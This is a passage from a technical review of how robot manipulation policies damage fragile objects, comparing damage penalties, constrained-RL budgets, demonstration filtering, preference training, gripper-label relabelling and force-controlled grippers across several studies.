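Damage to fragile objects depends heavily on the stiffness of the gripper's controller. With a controller one fifth as stiff, full closure on the egg would produce about 4.5 newtons instead of 22, and most eggs would survive the same command from the same policy. The safe success rates of Park and colleagues therefore apply to a policy with a particular gripper set-up. A user could protect eggs by choosing a softer setting, although the gripper might then drop heavy or slippery objects. The similarity of the commands across objects does not depend on how the simulator converts them into force,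 so it is stronger evidence than the success rates that the policies fail to adapt their grip.

Released policies may also look worse on unfamiliar tasks than they would after some training. This is a serious concern for the fragile objects on LIBERO, where the policies succeeded in only 12.3 per cent of episodes. Their safe success rate there was 1.9 per cent, mostly because they could not do the tasks. It is less of a concern for GR00T, which succeeded in about nine out of ten attempts on four of its eight tasks and still did damage in most of those successes.

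With 12 episodes per policy and object, the results for individual objects are rough. Three safe successes in 12 episodes give a Wilson interval of 9 to 53 per cent. The averages over many objects and policies are more reliable, but they cannot show which policy is best with eggs.

Evidence from real robots is scarce. Balaji and colleagues trained a policy for shelving and pouring on demonstrations collected without damage feedback, then ran it 20 times on a real arm. It completed 14 attempts, but only one of them safely. Damage included toppled bottles and water on a laptop. This confirms that policies can cause damage on real hardware as well as in simulation. However, the tasks were designed to make damage likely, and the policy was not one of the large released models.

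Fan and colleagues used a cheap SO-101 arm to put packaged food and drink into a box. They fine-tuned SmolVLA, a small VLA model, on 200 demonstrations and ran 40 episodes. The robot succeeded in 26. In four of those, the package slipped or fell before the intended release but still ended up in the box, and in one of the four the robot also moved another object.

Four in 26 is 15 per cent, with a Wilson interval from 6 to 34 per cent. One author judged each episode from video, and the labels record slips and displaced objects, not breakage. The arm has no sensors for joint torque or wrist force, so the pilot could not test the force limits that accounted for most of the violations in the simulated kitchens.

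## Damage penalties and damage budgets in reinforcement learning

A policy rewarded only for success learns to avoid damage only when the damage makes it fail. Designers can address this with a damage penalty, which subtracts damage from the reward, or a damage budget, which caps the average damage the policy may do.

### The penalty and its weight

Balaji and colleagues use the simplest form of penalty. At each step, the policy receives

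*r = R_task − w · d*

where *R_task* is the task reward, *d* is the mechanical, thermal and fluid damage done in that step, and *w* is a weight that the designer chooses.

Suppose a robot can shelve a cereal box in two ways. A shortcut always succeeds but does 0.5 damage on average, where 1 means the loss of a whole object. A careful route does 0.1 damage but succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A success earns 1 point, and doing nothing earns 0. The table also includes an untrained robot, which succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts and does 0.3 damage.

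| Behaviour | *w* = 0.2 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 3 | *w* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −3.00 |
| Careful route | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained attempt | 0.04 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.80 | −2.30 |

With a penalty weight of *w*, the careful route scores *0.7 − 0.1w* and the shortcut scores *1 − 0.5w*, so the careful route scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.75. Above 7, doing nothing scores higher than either. These thresholds assume that the robot already knows the careful route, so a suitable weight may be harder to find than the wide range suggests.

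### Refusing to touch anything

The untrained robot scores *0.1 − 0.3w*, which is negative for any *w* above about 0.33. With such a weight, the robot scores higher by keeping still than by attempting the task, and if it stops trying, it never discovers the careful route. Every weight that would make the careful route best is therefore large enough to stop this robot from learning it.

*Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that gives a robot negative rewards for high impact forces, which the paper compares to pain, and balances them with a positive reward for curiosity. Curiosity rewards generally encourage a robot to seek outcomes that it cannot yet predict, and this one focuses on the impact penalty. The paper reports that with this combination the robot explored safely and efficiently and handled fragile objects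 successfully.

In the example, an untrained attempt loses 0.2 points when *w* is 1, so a curiosity bonus of more than 0.2 points would make trying worthwhile. The bonus should shrink as contacts become predictable, but by then the robot may know the careful route, which earns 0.6 points without the bonus.

A designer can also start with a small damage weight and raise it as the robot improves, or start with a policy learned from demonstrations. If that policy succeeds in 60 per cent of its attempts and does 0.3 damage per attempt on average, attempting the task scores higher than not trying for any weight below 2. The designer could then choose a weight between 0.75 and 2, so that the robot keeps trying and the careful route still scores best.

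### Three experiments with health points

Balaji and colleagues tested their penalty on three tasks, two of which started from policies that had learned from demonstrations.

| Task | Starting policy | Training steps | Safe success without penalty | Safe success with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelve Cereal Box | Learned from demonstrations | 520,000 | 13% | 33% |
| Move Cup of Water | Learned from 50 demonstrations, half of them unsafe | 30,000 | 20% | 100% |
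| Place Plate | None | 100,000 | Almost 0% | Over 80% |

The shelf policy generates motions by refining random noise. During reinforcement learning, the policy stayed fixed while a separate network learned to choose the starting noise. That network can only select motions the original policy could already produce, which may be why the gain was smallest here. Damage fell during training while task completion stayed about the same. If each rate comes from 30 episodes, as in the paper's imitation-learning tests, safe successes rose from 4 to 10, a difference that chance could explain.

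For this task, Balaji and colleagues rescaled the damage to lie between −1 and 0, because a success earned only 1 point. Without rescaling, destroying one wine glass would have subtracted 100 points, and the robot might well have learned not to touch the box.

In Move Cup of Water, the robot carries a cup to a fixed goal near an electrical hazard. The starting policy always completed the task, but safely only a fifth of the time. The reward was the negative distance to the goal, plus 300 points on arrival, minus the damage multiplied by a weight of 1. At that weight, a robot could take 99 health points off an object, deliver the cup and still gain 201 points before counting distance. The designers limited this by ending the episode with a large negative reward as soon as any object's health reached zero.

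The paper compares the shelf and cup policies with the same policies before the extra training, but not with policies given the same extra training on task reward alone. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from the penalty, although the cup policy already succeeded every time and so had little left to learn from the task reward.

The comparison is cleaner in Place Plate, where both policies were trained from scratch for the same number of steps. The policy trained on the task reward alone learned to drop the plate, while the one trained with an added damage penalty of weight 2 learned to put it down gently. This is good evidence that a penalty can remove a shortcut when the safe alternative is easy to find, as it probably was here, because the robot started with the plate already in its gripper.

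Balaji and colleagues published one penalty weight per task. Runs with several weights would show how wide the useful range is and at what weight the robot stops attempting the task.

### From a penalty to a budget

A weight is hard to choose because few people know how many successes a broken glass is worth. A limit on damage may be easier to state. In the appendix to their paper, Balaji and colleagues show how their health points fit a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a budget *ĉ* to the usual decision process:

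*maximise E[Σ γᵗ R_task]  subject to  E[Σ γᵗ d] ≤ ĉ*

The symbol *E* stands for the average over many episodes. The standard way to solve this problem is to bring the limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier *λ*, which can't be negative:

*E[Σ γᵗ (R_task − λ · d)] + λ · ĉ*

The last term does not depend on what the robot does. For a fixed *λ*, training under a budget is therefore the same as training with a penalty of weight *w* = *λ*. The difference is that the algorithm adjusts *λ* as it goes:

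1. The policy makes a batch of attempts, and the program records the average damage *D*.
2. The program updates the multiplier, *λ ← max(0, λ + α · (D − ĉ))*, where *α* sets the speed of adjustment.
3. The training procedure improves the policy on *R_task − λ · d*, and the cycle starts again.

The penalty weight rises when damage exceeds the budget and falls when damage is below it. *SafeDojo* (2026), a training method for VLA models, uses a budget of 0.2 and a step size *α* of 0.05, so an average damage of 0.4 in a batch raises the weight by 0.01.

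In the shelf example, a damage budget of 0.2 falls between the careful route's damage (0.1) and the shortcut's (0.5). The best policy within this budget takes the shortcut in a quarter of its episodes, which gives 77.5 per cent success and exactly 0.2 damage. This mixture requires a multiplier of 0.75, at which the two routes score the same. If the multiplier is slightly lower, the shortcut scores better and damage exceeds the budget, while if it is slightly higher, the careful route scores better and damage falls well below the budget. The multiplier may therefore keep crossing 0.75 as the policy switches between the two routes. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists such oscillation among the method's weaknesses.

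If the damage budget is very tight, the best policy again includes doing nothing. With a budget of 0.05, it takes the careful route in half of the episodes and does nothing in the rest, so it succeeds in only 35 per cent of all episodes.

### What an average allows

This budget limits only the average damage per episode, so a robot can destroy an object and still stay within it. Suppose the budget is 5 health points per episode. A robot that does no damage in 19 episodes and destroys a wine glass with 100 health points in the twentieth averages exactly 5 points per episode. It can repeat this indefinitely without exceeding the budget.

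Balaji and colleagues describe the budget as the most health the robot or any object may lose over an episode, but their formula does not enforce this limit. The formula is also much weaker than their 95-point rule for a safe success in imitation learning, which applies to every episode.

Discounting loosens the budget further. With *γ* at 0.95, a glass that breaks after 30 decisions counts as about 21 points instead of 100. The same budget then allows this breakage in nearly one episode out of four. A designer who cares about total damage should leave damage undiscounted, or at least check the undiscounted total after training.

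To make breakage rare, it is better to set the cost to 1 when any object loses more than 5 points in an episode and to 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of episodes with damage, and a budget of 0.01 allows one such episode in a hundred. However, this cost does not measure how bad the damage was.

Hu and colleagues object that penalties discourage harm without forbidding it. Raising the penalty weight or lowering the damage budget does not answer this objection. Guaranteeing that each action is harmless requires something outside the policy.

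### Separate cost signals since 2019

Damage budgets require the simulator to report damage separately from the task reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for research on safe exploration and introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments. According to Packt Hub, Safety Gym had 18 environments for safe exploration and 9 more for checking task performance separately from safety. Its costs recorded hazards such as collisions or getting too close to obstacles, mostly in navigation, but did not estimate what would break.

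In its announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI stressed that algorithms should be safe even while they learn. Work on simulated damage can relax this demand, because a robot can break any number of simulated glasses in training as long as it has learned not to break glasses before it is used in a real kitchen.

SafeVLA (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a budget and multiplier to VLA models. Its benchmark, Safety-CHORES, puts a wheeled robot with an arm in simulated homes to find, pick up or fetch objects. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the SafeVLA policy on the same episodes, one optimised for the task and the other trained for safety.

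| Task | Success, task version | Success, safety version | Average cost, task version | Average cost, safety version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 89.4% | 92.5% | 1.66 | 0.40 |
| Find an object | 78.0% | 85.0% | 7.97 | 1.12 |
| Fetch an object | 48.8% | 57.0% | 15.05 | 3.47 |

In these homes, the safety version's cost was 76 to 86 per cent lower and it succeeded more often on every task, perhaps because a robot that keeps bumping into furniture has trouble reaching its target. But substantial risk remained. In a separate test with small disturbances to the robot's movements, the safety version succeeded in 55 per cent of fetching episodes, but it succeeded without a violation in only 29 per cent of episodes.

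### SafeDojo and the source of its gains

*SafeDojo* uses the same kind of multiplier but trains the policy in a learned video model instead of a physics simulator. The video model predicts what the camera would show if the robot took a proposed series of actions. One network estimates from the predicted frames whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the probability that the robot touches an obstacle at each step. The collision score for an attempt is the average of its 16 highest probabilities.

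The policy makes 16 attempts from each starting point. The program expresses each attempt's reward and cost as standard deviations above or below the group's average, then subtracts *λ* times the cost figure from the reward figure. The designer therefore does not have to convert contacts into points. However, if all 16 attempts are equally dangerous, each gets a cost figure of zero and none is penalised, however high *λ* is.

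The paper compares seven systems on SafeLIBERO, the LIBERO tasks with added obstacles. All seven started from the same policy, trained on collision-free demonstrations. The table gives six of the results for Level I, where the obstacle stands near the target. A success counts as unsafe if the robot touched an obstacle.

| System | Uses a safety signal | Success rate | Safe success rate | Unsafe share of successes |
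|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | No | 52.1% | 39.0% | 25% |
| PPO | No | 54.1% | 39.9% | 26% |
| WMPO | No | 60.6% | 44.9% | 26% |
| AEGIS | At run time | 32.4% | 28.5% | 12% |
| SafeVLA | In training | 54.3% | 45.0% | 17% |
| SafeDojo | In training | 64.5% | 53.3% | 17% |

The reinforcement learning methods PPO and WMPO, which reward only the task, raised the success rate but left the unsafe share unchanged. Both methods with a cost signal reduced that share to about 17 per cent. This is some of the clearest evidence that a separate cost changes how the robot succeeds, not just how often.

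SafeDojo led SafeVLA by 8.25 points in safe success because it completed more tasks; its successes were no more likely to be safe. On Level II, where the obstacle is further along the path and none of the systems had trained, SafeDojo scored 49.62 per cent and SafeVLA 49.50 per cent, a difference of one episode if the level has its usual 800. The link between cost signals and unsafe shares is also weaker on that level, because WoVR, a seventh system, had no cost signal but matched the two systems that did.

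AEGIS had the cleanest successes but the lowest success rate. Hu and colleagues had found that AEGIS raised the success rate of π0.5, so the benefit of a run-time layer seems to depend heavily on the policy it is added to.

### Does a budget remove the need to choose a weight?

*SafeDojo* argues that a fixed penalty is sensitive to its hand-picked weight and that an adjustable multiplier avoids this problem, but its own tests give little support for the claim. On a single task, the safe success rate was 48 per cent with the adjustable multiplier and 46 per cent with the fixed penalty, while the robot completed the task more often with the fixed penalty (68 against 60 per cent).

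The starting value of the multiplier mattered far more. On the same task, safe success was 38 per cent with a starting value of 0.1, 58 per cent with 0.2 and 26 per cent with 0.6. The update rule helps explain this, because with costs between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.2, the multiplier can fall by at most 0.01 per update. It would need at least 40 updates to fall from 0.6 to 0.2, and training lasted only 20 to 100. A short run with a budget is therefore almost the same as one with a fixed penalty, and the designer still has to choose the penalty's weight.

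### Penalising only where there is danger

Tayal and Nambi raise another objection to multipliers. A penalty that applies everywhere makes the policy cautious even in states where nothing is at risk. *ShieldVLA* instead estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from where it is:

*V(s) = max over policies of minₜ γᵗ · ℓ(sₜ)*

The margin *ℓ* is positive in a safe state and negative in a violation. If *V* is negative, every policy will eventually break the limit. During training, a network learns to estimate this value for each action. When the estimate indicates that the proposed action is safe, the policy learns from the task reward alone. Otherwise, it learns only to return to safety.

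The margin comes from a vision-language model that scores images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. The table compares ShieldVLA with SafeVLA in the three environments where the robot has an arm. In the navigation task, the robot only has to reach a location. Success here means reaching the goal with no violation.

| Environment | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA |
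|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-CHORES, navigation | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES, fetching | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Reaching past a cylinder | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57 per cent over five environments, but the reductions in their published results average about 47 per cent. Cost still fell and success rose in all five. To test the switch itself, they replaced it on a wheeled robot with an ordinary penalty based on the same safety estimate. Safe success dropped from 54 to 33 per cent and cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8. The switch therefore seems to help, though it has been tested directly only on a navigation task.

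### Low cost for the wrong reason

A low cost may mean the robot took a safer path, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that it may also mean the episode ended before the robot made any progress. In one of their episodes, a robot has to go to an apple. The unmodified policy fails with a cost of 23. A second system, which picks actions by how safe the next move looks, ends the episode early with a cost of 3. A third reaches the apple with a cost of 11. Ranking the systems by cost alone would put the second one first, even though it didn't reach the apple.

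The same thing happened on a larger scale in the fetching test with disturbed movements. Choosing the safest-looking next move cut the average cost by 54 per cent, but overall success fell from 55 to 38 per cent. Even the share of episodes that succeeded with no violation fell, from 28.6 to 23.1 per cent. These systems act at run time, but a policy under a damage budget can also lower its cost while succeeding less often.

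In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) found a similar problem in simulated driving. On a racing track, none of their policies completed the route, and a lower cost largely reflected less distance travelled. In heavy traffic, their method reduced the share of very costly episodes from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent. But 28.6 per cent of its episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2 per cent for the standard method, so part of the gain may come from cars that barely moved.

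### What a training signal needs

These experiments suggest four requirements for a damage signal in training. The first is that it should be graded, so that a slightly gentler push scores slightly better. Tayal and Nambi tested this by replacing their graded margin with a plain record of collisions. Success in reaching past a cylinder fell from 45 to 25 per cent because the policy became too cautious. Success in fetching, however, rose from 49 to 60 per cent, though cost also rose.

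Health points can record partial damage, but the wine glass in *OOPSIEVERSE* takes partial damage over such a narrow range of loads that a policy pressing with a load of 14 receives no penalty, even though 16 would break the glass. The published penalty also has no upper limit. A load of 40 on the glass gives 2,500 points of damage in one step, although the glass has only 100 health points to lose. Subtracting lost health from the reward instead would cap the penalty, but the robot would then receive no penalty for pressing on a glass that is already broken.

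The signal should also arrive close to the action that caused the damage. If the program reports a cracked egg only at the end of a 300-step episode, the training procedure has to work out which step cracked it. Even a signal at the moment of collision comes too late to serve as a warning. Tetteh and Fleming tried to give earlier warning by using CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to compare each view with descriptions of an imminent crash. The match scores did not rise in the 40 steps before collisions. Their method also averaged the scores over whole episodes before adjusting the multiplier, which would have erased the timing of any warning.

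A robot should not be able to improve its score without becoming more careful, but ending an episode when something breaks can allow this. If the robot loses 0.5 points per step for being half a metre from its goal, it loses 150 points over 300 more steps of failure. It would then score higher by breaking a vase immediately, unless the penalty for ending the episode exceeds 150 points. The robot also receives no penalty for damaging objects that the program does not track, so it may learn to push things out of its way towards those objects.

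Finally, the policy has to observe something that predicts the damage. The shelf policy receives images that label each object, so it can learn to treat the wine glass differently from the flour. The policy for moving the cup receives only the poses of the hand and the cup. It can learn a path that is safe in the training scene, but its inputs would not change if someone moved the electrical hazard. A policy without touch or force sensing can tell an egg from a stone of the same shape only by the image or the instruction. If neither shows the difference, the policy can learn only one grip for both, even with a perfect damage penalty.

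## Training from demonstrations with damage information

Damage penalties work through trial and error, but most VLA models learn by copying demonstrations, including any damage in them.

Demonstrators often don't know they have caused damage, because they cannot feel how hard the arm presses and standard simulators don't show when something breaks. Researchers can show them the damage during recording, or use damage estimates afterwards to decide what the policy should copy.

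### Live health bars

Balaji and colleagues gave operators a live health bar for each tracked object. The program can also tint damaged objects red to show where the damage is happening.

They recorded demonstrations of five tasks, half with the health bars and half with plain video.

| Task | Main danger | With health bars | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelve Cereal Box | Knocking fragile objects | 45 | 45 |
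| Lift Egg | Crushing the egg | 45 | 45 |
| Add Firewood | Overheating the robot | 30 | 30 |
| Pour Water | Wetting a laptop | 30 | 30 |
| Wipe Countertop | Overloading the robot | 30 | 30 |

These numbers add up to 360. The paper also gives totals of 90 and 450, which do not match its own per-task table.

For each task, Balaji and colleagues trained a policy on each of five versions of the data:

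- all demonstrations
- only those recorded with health bars
- only those recorded without health bars
- all demonstrations except those in which any object's health fell below 95
- all demonstrations, minus the time steps that led to more than 5 points of damage within the next eight steps

They ran every policy 30 times per task, varying the positions and sizes of the objects. On Wipe Countertop, the policy trained on all demonstrations completed the task every time, but safely in only 35 per cent of episodes. (That figure must be rounded, since 30 episodes cannot give exactly 35 per cent.)

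Results were similar on all five tasks. Policies trained on all the data, or on data recorded without health bars, usually completed the task but often did damage. The three versions that used health information had clearly higher safe completion rates and only slightly lower overall completion rates. On the shelf, the policy trained without damaging episodes mostly kept to the side with the paper bag, while the policy trained without health feedback kept pushing towards the fragile objects.

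The comparison between demonstrations recorded with and without health bars is the easiest to interpret, because the two sets are the same size. It suggests that people steer more carefully when they can see the damage. Comparisons with the full data set are harder to interpret because it has twice as many demonstrations, which may be why its completion rate is higher.

The simulated tests also share a weakness with the filter, because both use DamageSim and the same cut-off of 95 points. If DamageSim wrongly scores a hard push as harmless, the filter keeps the push in the training data and the test counts it as safe.

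### What filtering discards

If a demonstrator grips the cereal box well and lifts it carefully past the bottles but knocks the wine glass at the end, removing the episode also removes the good grip and lift. Such losses matter with at most 90 demonstrations per task, and they are unlikely to be random. People do more damage when objects stand in awkward places, so filtering may leave the fewest examples of the situations where the robot most needs guidance.

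Removing individual time steps preserves more of the data, but the filter checks only the next eight steps. Balaji and colleagues chose eight because their policy outputs eight actions at a time, and they acknowledge that this is short-sighted. Suppose the demonstrator turns towards the glass at step 40 and hits it at step 60. The filter removes steps 52 to 59 but keeps the turn. The policy still learns to move towards the glass, and has fewer examples of how to act once it is close.

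A window of 20 steps would remove the turn, but also any harmless steps in between. A window as long as the episode would remove everything before the collision and keep only what came after it, when the glass had already fallen. Slow damage is even harder to catch, because the mistake may be to put the robot's arm beside a fire, where it warms up for many steps before its temperature passes the limit.

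### A test on a real arm

The policies that managed only one safe success in 20 attempts on a real arm had learned from the demonstrations recorded without health bars. Balaji and colleagues gave the same test to policies trained on the full set without the damaging episodes. Both kinds learned in simulation and then ran on a Franka Panda arm. Each kind made ten attempts at shelving the cereal box and ten at pouring at least 10 millilitres of water into a cup. The published rates imply the following counts:

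| Outcome | Without health bars | Damaging episodes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 1 | 13 |
| Unsafe success | 13 | 2 |
| Safe failure | 4 | 4 |
| Unsafe failure | 2 | 1 |

Unsafe behaviour fell from 75 to 15 per cent of attempts, while completion was about the same, at 70 and 75 per cent. The drop in unsafe behaviour is 60 percentage points, or four fifths of the original rate, though the paper calls it a 60 per cent reduction. The 95 per cent Wilson intervals for unsafe behaviour, 53 to 89 per cent and 5 to 36 per cent, do not overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

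This is stronger evidence than the simulated results because the researchers judged safety by eye, not with DamageSim. However, they could have missed a hairline crack or a strained joint, and anyone who knows which policy is running may judge it more leniently. Blind ratings from video would reduce that bias.

The filtered set included demonstrations recorded with health bars, so the improvement may come from more careful operators, from the filter or from both. Training a third policy on filtered demonstrations from operators who had no health bars would isolate the effect of filtering. The real-world policies received the positions of the objects directly, so the test provides little evidence about whether a robot can recognise fragile objects from camera images.

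### Learning from pairs of successes

Filtering discards damaging episodes, although they contain information about what to avoid. Fan and colleagues used these episodes in preference training, which compares two attempts and shifts the policy towards the better one. They applied this method to π0.5 on the ten tasks in LIBERO's Spatial suite.

The policy made eight attempts from each of 200 starting states. Of the 1,600 attempts, 1,577 succeeded, and 202 of those successes broke a safety limit. These attempts supplied the 607 pairs of safe and unsafe successes with matching starting states. For each pair, training minimises

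*log(1 + exp(β · [ΔL(safe) − ΔL(unsafe)])) + λ · L(safe)*

Here *L* is the policy's average error in reproducing the actions of an episode, and *ΔL* is the change in that error since training began. Fan and colleagues set *β* to 200 and *λ* to 20. At the start both changes are zero, so the first term is log 2, or about 0.69. If the error on the safe episode falls by 0.005 and the error on the unsafe one rises by 0.005, the first term drops to about 0.13. The second term keeps the policy good at reproducing the safe episode. The first term only compares the two errors, so the policy could lower it by getting worse at both episodes, as long as its error rose more on the unsafe one. In early runs with *β* at 500 or 1,000, the errors on both kinds of episode rose.

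The table compares preference training with simply copying selected successes. Each policy ran on the same 200 test episodes.

| Training | Success rate | Safety rate | Unsafe successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 99.5% | 85.0% | 29 |
| Copying random successes | 99.0% | 84.0% | 31 |
| Copying random safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% | 28 |
| Copying safe successes, mostly from the two worst tasks | 99.5% | 88.0% | 23 |
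| Preference training, run 1 | 100.0% | 94.5% | 11 |
| Preference training, run 2 | 97.0% | 89.5% | 16 |
| Preference training, run 3 | 99.0% | 88.5% | 22 |

Averaged over the three runs, the safety rate rose from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent, while the success rate fell only slightly, from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent. The size of the safety gain is less certain, since it ranged from 3.5 to 9.5 points across runs.

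Training π0.5 to copy only its safe successes barely helped, which seems to conflict with the results of Balaji and colleagues. Filtering probably had little effect because 87 per cent of the successes were already safe. Removing the rest changed the data little, so the policy was mostly trained to do what it already did. Filtering probably helps more when a large share of the demonstrations are unsafe.

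The same scoring program, with the same limits, labelled the training pairs and judged the results. The test used new starting states but the same ten tasks. Almost all the unsafe successes in the training data involved pushing a neighbouring object more than 5 millimetres, so the policy mainly learned to nudge fewer objects. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to prefer one successful path over another. To find out whether it also breaks less, researchers would have to score it with a separate damage measure, preferably on tasks with fragile objects.

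Preference training also needs a policy that sometimes completes the task safely. Of the 202 unsafe successes, 32 had no safe success from the same starting state, so they could not form a pair. The method would have no pairs for a task that no policy completes within the limits, such as RoboCasa's drawer-to-counter task.

### Relabelling the gripper commands

Choosing better episodes cannot teach a policy how hard to grip if every recording describes the grip as simply "closed". Park and colleagues therefore changed the labels inside the demonstrations. They used Bridge, a collection of real-robot demonstrations with 53,192 episodes, and proceeded in three steps:

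1. A language model read the written instructions, named the object that the robot handled and judged whether a full-strength grip could permanently damage a real one.
2. The researchers set a target force for each type of object. Where they had both estimates, they chose the midpoint between the force that lifts the object and the force that damages it. Otherwise they added a margin to the lifting force.
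3. They converted the force into a gripper position. With their controller settings, each jaw has to aim 1 millimetre further in for every newton of force.

For an egg that needs 0.43 newtons to lift and starts to crack at 5.1, the midpoint is about 2.8 newtons, so each jaw would aim 2.8 millimetres past where it meets the shell. Park and colleagues changed the closing commands in 8,836 episodes, about a sixth of the collection, and left the arm movements unchanged. They then trained QwenGR00T, the policy whose public version had the highest success rate in their SimplerEnv tests.

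On the six more fragile objects, the success rate fell from 70.8 to 38.9 per cent, while the safe success rate rose from 13.9 to 25.0 per cent. The share of successes that left the object intact rose from 19.6 to 64.3 per cent. The table gives the counts, with 12 episodes per object.

| Object | Successes, public version | Safe successes, public version | Successes, retrained | Safe successes, retrained |
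|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cherry tomato | 12 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Boiled potato | 11 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Strawberry | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Small paper cup | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Portion cup | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All six | 51 | 10 | 28 | 18 |

Seven of the eight additional safe successes come from the boiled potato. The retrained policy moved the egg only once, and damaged it. The potato result is convincing, but the approximate 95 per cent interval for the overall gain in safe success runs from −2 to 24 points, which includes zero.

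To check whether the retrained policy had learned to grip everything weakly, Park and colleagues tested both versions on a slippery ice cube, which a weak grip would drop. The public version succeeded in 6 of 12 episodes and the retrained one in 7. Both closed the gripper almost fully, so the retrained policy does adjust its grip to the object.

However, it did not learn to protect cups. The Bridge instructions mostly say "cup" without naming the material, so the new labels did not distinguish paper cups from sturdier ones. More specific labels might fix this, but someone would have to look at the images to write them.

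The two versions differ in more than their labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the labels' effect. The public version had also learned from a second data set, RT-1. The retrained one used only Bridge, updated a small set of added weights in its language component and started with a new, untrained action component. These differences could explain some of the lost success. Even with foods that neither version damaged, successes fell from 12 to 9 for walnuts and from 12 to 6 for plums. A fair test would train the same model twice in the same way, once with the original labels and once with the new ones.

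The force targets and the test's damage thresholds both draw partly on the ManiPhysicsZoo library. If the library overestimates the strength of a potato, the force targets for gripping it will be too high, and the test won't count the excess force as damaging.

### A gripper has to be able to press lightly

This training does not help if the gripper cannot apply a low enough force. Kang, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare the force ranges of common grippers in *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper*. The lowest force setting is 30 newtons on the Franka Hand, 20 on the Robotiq 2F-85 and 3 on the OnRobot RG2. In their tests, picking up a potato chip took between 0.9 and 1.8 newtons. They built a gripper for about 150 dollars that can be set as low as 0.45 newtons.

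A gripper can also hold an object lightly by stopping at the right width, as in the simulations of Park and colleagues. But the right width varies more than the right force. Two potato chips of slightly different sizes need different widths but nearly the same force. A cherry tomato that has softened for two days looks the same, but the gripper has to close further to hold it. A policy that controls width has to infer the right width each time, whereas one that controls force can use the same setting.

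Kang and colleagues also tried to help operators who cannot feel what they are doing. Their operator wears two finger rings connected to a motor, which resists like a spring and measures how hard the person squeezes. The robot's gripper applies a matching force, which is stored in the recording. The policy can then copy the recorded force, so no one has to estimate it later from the object's name.

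The evaluation covered six real tasks, including picking up tofu, chips and small bags of milk, with 50 demonstrations per task and 30 attempts by each policy at each task. A grasp counted as stable if the object did not slip, break, leak or deform too much.

| Policy | Stable grasps, width control | Stable grasps, force control |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy with touch | 17.2% | 30.0% |
| The same with a pretrained touch encoder | 27.2% | 32.8% |
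| RETAF | 36.1% | 59.4% |

Every comparison used the same gripper and demonstrations, so the hardware cannot explain the differences. Force control helped all three policies, but the choice of policy mattered about as much. RETAF, the method Kang and colleagues propose, uses two policies. A slower one moves the arm and controls when the gripper opens or closes, while a small, fast one uses a wrist camera and touch sensors to set the force more than 30 times per second.

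Some form of force control is therefore necessary for this kind of gentleness, but it is not enough. In a separate test on three of the tasks, RETAF achieved stable grasps in 60.0 per cent of attempts. Without touch sensing the rate fell to 36.7 per cent, and with only five force updates per second it fell to 26.7 per cent. The ordinary diffusion policy with force control often squeezed too hard and broke the object, even though the people it learned from had not.
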